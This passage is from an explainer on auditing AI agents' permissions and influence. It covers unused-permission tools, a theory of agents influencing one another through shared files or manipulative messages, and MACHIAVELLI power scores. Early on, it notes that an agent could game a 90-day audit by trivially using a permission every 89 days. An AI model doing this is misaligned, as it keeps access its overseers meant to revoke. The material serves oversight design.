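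An unused permission may also be important. A program that restores backups after a disaster might go years without running, and a tool with a 90-day window would recommend removing its access. An agent that wanted to keep a permission could also easily game the tool by using the permission for something trivial once every 89 days.

The tools cover AI agents that run under their own accounts. If an agent uses a person's login, as the agents in bank accounts do, the log mixes the agent's actions with the person's. Cloud providers have begun to separate them. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities, so each agent's permissions can be compared with the ones it uses.

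The comparison probably predicts less for an AI agent than for ordinary software. A payroll program makes much the same calls every month, so three months without using a permission is good evidence that the program doesn't need it. An agent decides what to do as it goes along, and a new instruction may lead it to use a permission it has ignored for months. This makes unused permissions more dangerous and makes it harder to know which ones the agent will need.

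### From permissions to possible influence

Comparing each account's permissions with its own log still misses what agents can do through one another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, tries to work this out from permissions alone, before any agent has acted. Parisel starts from *least privilege*, the old security principle that an account should have only the permissions its task requires, and argues that it isn't enough for AI agents, because an agent can also benefit from the permissions of agents it influences.

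The method draws a map of which agents could influence which. For an arrow from agent U to agent V, two conditions must hold.

The agents must be able to *meet*, which means that either U can write to something V can read, such as a shared file, or the two can message each other. Parisel treats messaging as two-way even if only one agent gives the orders, since a reply can contain instructions that manipulate its reader.

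The possible influence must also be large enough. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, departments at depth 1, teams at depth 2 and so on. The distance between two different resources is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with how sensitive they are. Two resources in different departments are at least 0.5 apart. Two in the same department are at most 0.25 apart, so sensitivity never makes a pair within one department outrank a pair that spans two. When the agents meet through a shared resource, the possible influence of U on V is the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read. The firm picks a threshold, and only agents that reach it get an arrow.

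Suppose the reviewing agent can write to a folder of supplier notes in the finance department, and the purchasing agent reads that folder. The reviewing agent can also edit a parts list in engineering, and the purchasing agent can read another finance team's payment records, with F = 1.5. The largest distance is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, an arrow runs from the reviewing agent to the purchasing agent, and the reviewing agent's *effective autonomy* includes the authority to place $2 million of orders, even though an inventory of its own account would show a budget of zero.

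This improves on listing each agent's holdings separately because it can reveal agents that act through others. But the score depends on how widely the agents' permissions spread across the company, not on how much is at stake. If the firm takes away the reviewing agent's access to engineering, the largest distance falls to 1.5 × 0.125 = 0.19 and the arrow disappears. Yet the notes folder is unchanged, and the reviewing agent might still steer the orders through it. A firm that relied on the map alone could easily overlook this route. Parisel leaves such local contacts to ordinary access controls and says that the distance doesn't measure how severe an operation is.

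The map includes only agents, so it also omits the reviewing agent's influence on the procurement manager, which is the only influence that agent has exercised so far.

Parisel describes the score as a measure of risk in how a system is set up, not as evidence that anything has happened. A log can supply that evidence. If the purchasing agent read the notes folder 300 times last year, the arrow represents a channel in regular use, and the firm could withhold some of the notes at random to find out how much they matter. If the agent never opened the folder, the firm can close the channel without losing anything. The map includes channels that nobody has used, which a log would miss, and the log helps the firm decide which channels to deal with first.

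### One score or several?

Once an auditor has both readings, it is tempting to add them up. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark shows what that can hide. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes, labeled for harmful and power-seeking behavior. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe how it scores power, which it defines as the ability to influence the state of the world. For each playthrough it adds up four quantities over all the scenes:

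power = physical impact + money + effects on well-being + social influence.

The money term records the economic impact of the character's actions, so it mostly tracks gains in the resources the character holds. The social term records the influence the character has exercised directly on other characters. The sum gives a point of each equal weight.

Mujtaba and colleagues ran two agents based on LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, on ten of the games. They instructed one to collect achievements and points, and the other to be kind, follow moral rules and not be power-hungry. An agent that picks its actions at random scores 100 on every line.

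| | Told to collect points | Told to be good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effects on well-being | 100.8 | 104.2 |
| Physical impact | 100.0 | 100.2 |
| Money | 102.8 | 97.1 |
| Social influence | 98.6 | 83.8 |
| All power | 101.0 | 99.4 |

Going by the total, the moral instructions made almost no difference. But social influence was about 15 points lower, and the total hides this almost entirely. A simple average of the four lines would have fallen by about 4 points, so social influence seems to get less than a quarter of the weight. That is presumably because the benchmark adds the raw points before scaling them, and whichever quantity has the biggest raw numbers then dominates. (With only ten games, part of the 15 points may be chance.)

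Adding gains in money to influence can also count the same power twice. If a character earns 60 points of money and spends it to bribe an official, gaining 40 points of social influence, it scores 100 unless the spending is subtracted. A character that uses a good argument to get the official to do the same thing scores 40.

The other approach is to keep the two measurements separate. The AI Power Disparity Index, proposed in 2025, is meant to track power among technology companies, governments, universities and the public. It rates organizations and people, not AI agents, but its structure would carry over to agents. For each pair of actors, A and B, it lists six things: A's resources, the means by which A can use them, which of B's actions A can affect, how much A changes the probability of those actions, what the attempt costs A, and what refusing costs B. The first is a stock measure,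 the fourth is Dahl's M, and the last two are Harsanyi's costs.

The proposed index has not yet been used to measure anything. Its indicators are to be chosen through repeated rounds of expert surveys and interviews. The proposal also allows totals across dimensions, with the caveat that the dimensions may not be comparable.

Filled in for the two invented agents, the list looks like this.

| | Purchasing agent, over a supplier | Reviewing agent, over the procurement manager |
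| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources | $2 million of spending authority | Access to suppliers' quotes |
| Means | Placing or withholding orders | Messages |
| Actions it can affect | What the supplier makes and delivers | Which supplier she chooses |
| Change in probability | Unknown, since it placed no orders in November | 0.5, from the experiment with withheld objections |
| Cost to the agent | The price of the order | A few cents of computing |
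| Cost of refusing | The profit on the order, less what the supplier could earn elsewhere | The risk of missing a hidden charge |

A single score would require replacing "unknown" with a number. Because nobody has tested the purchasing agent, it would look weak if that number were zero and strong if it were the size of the budget.
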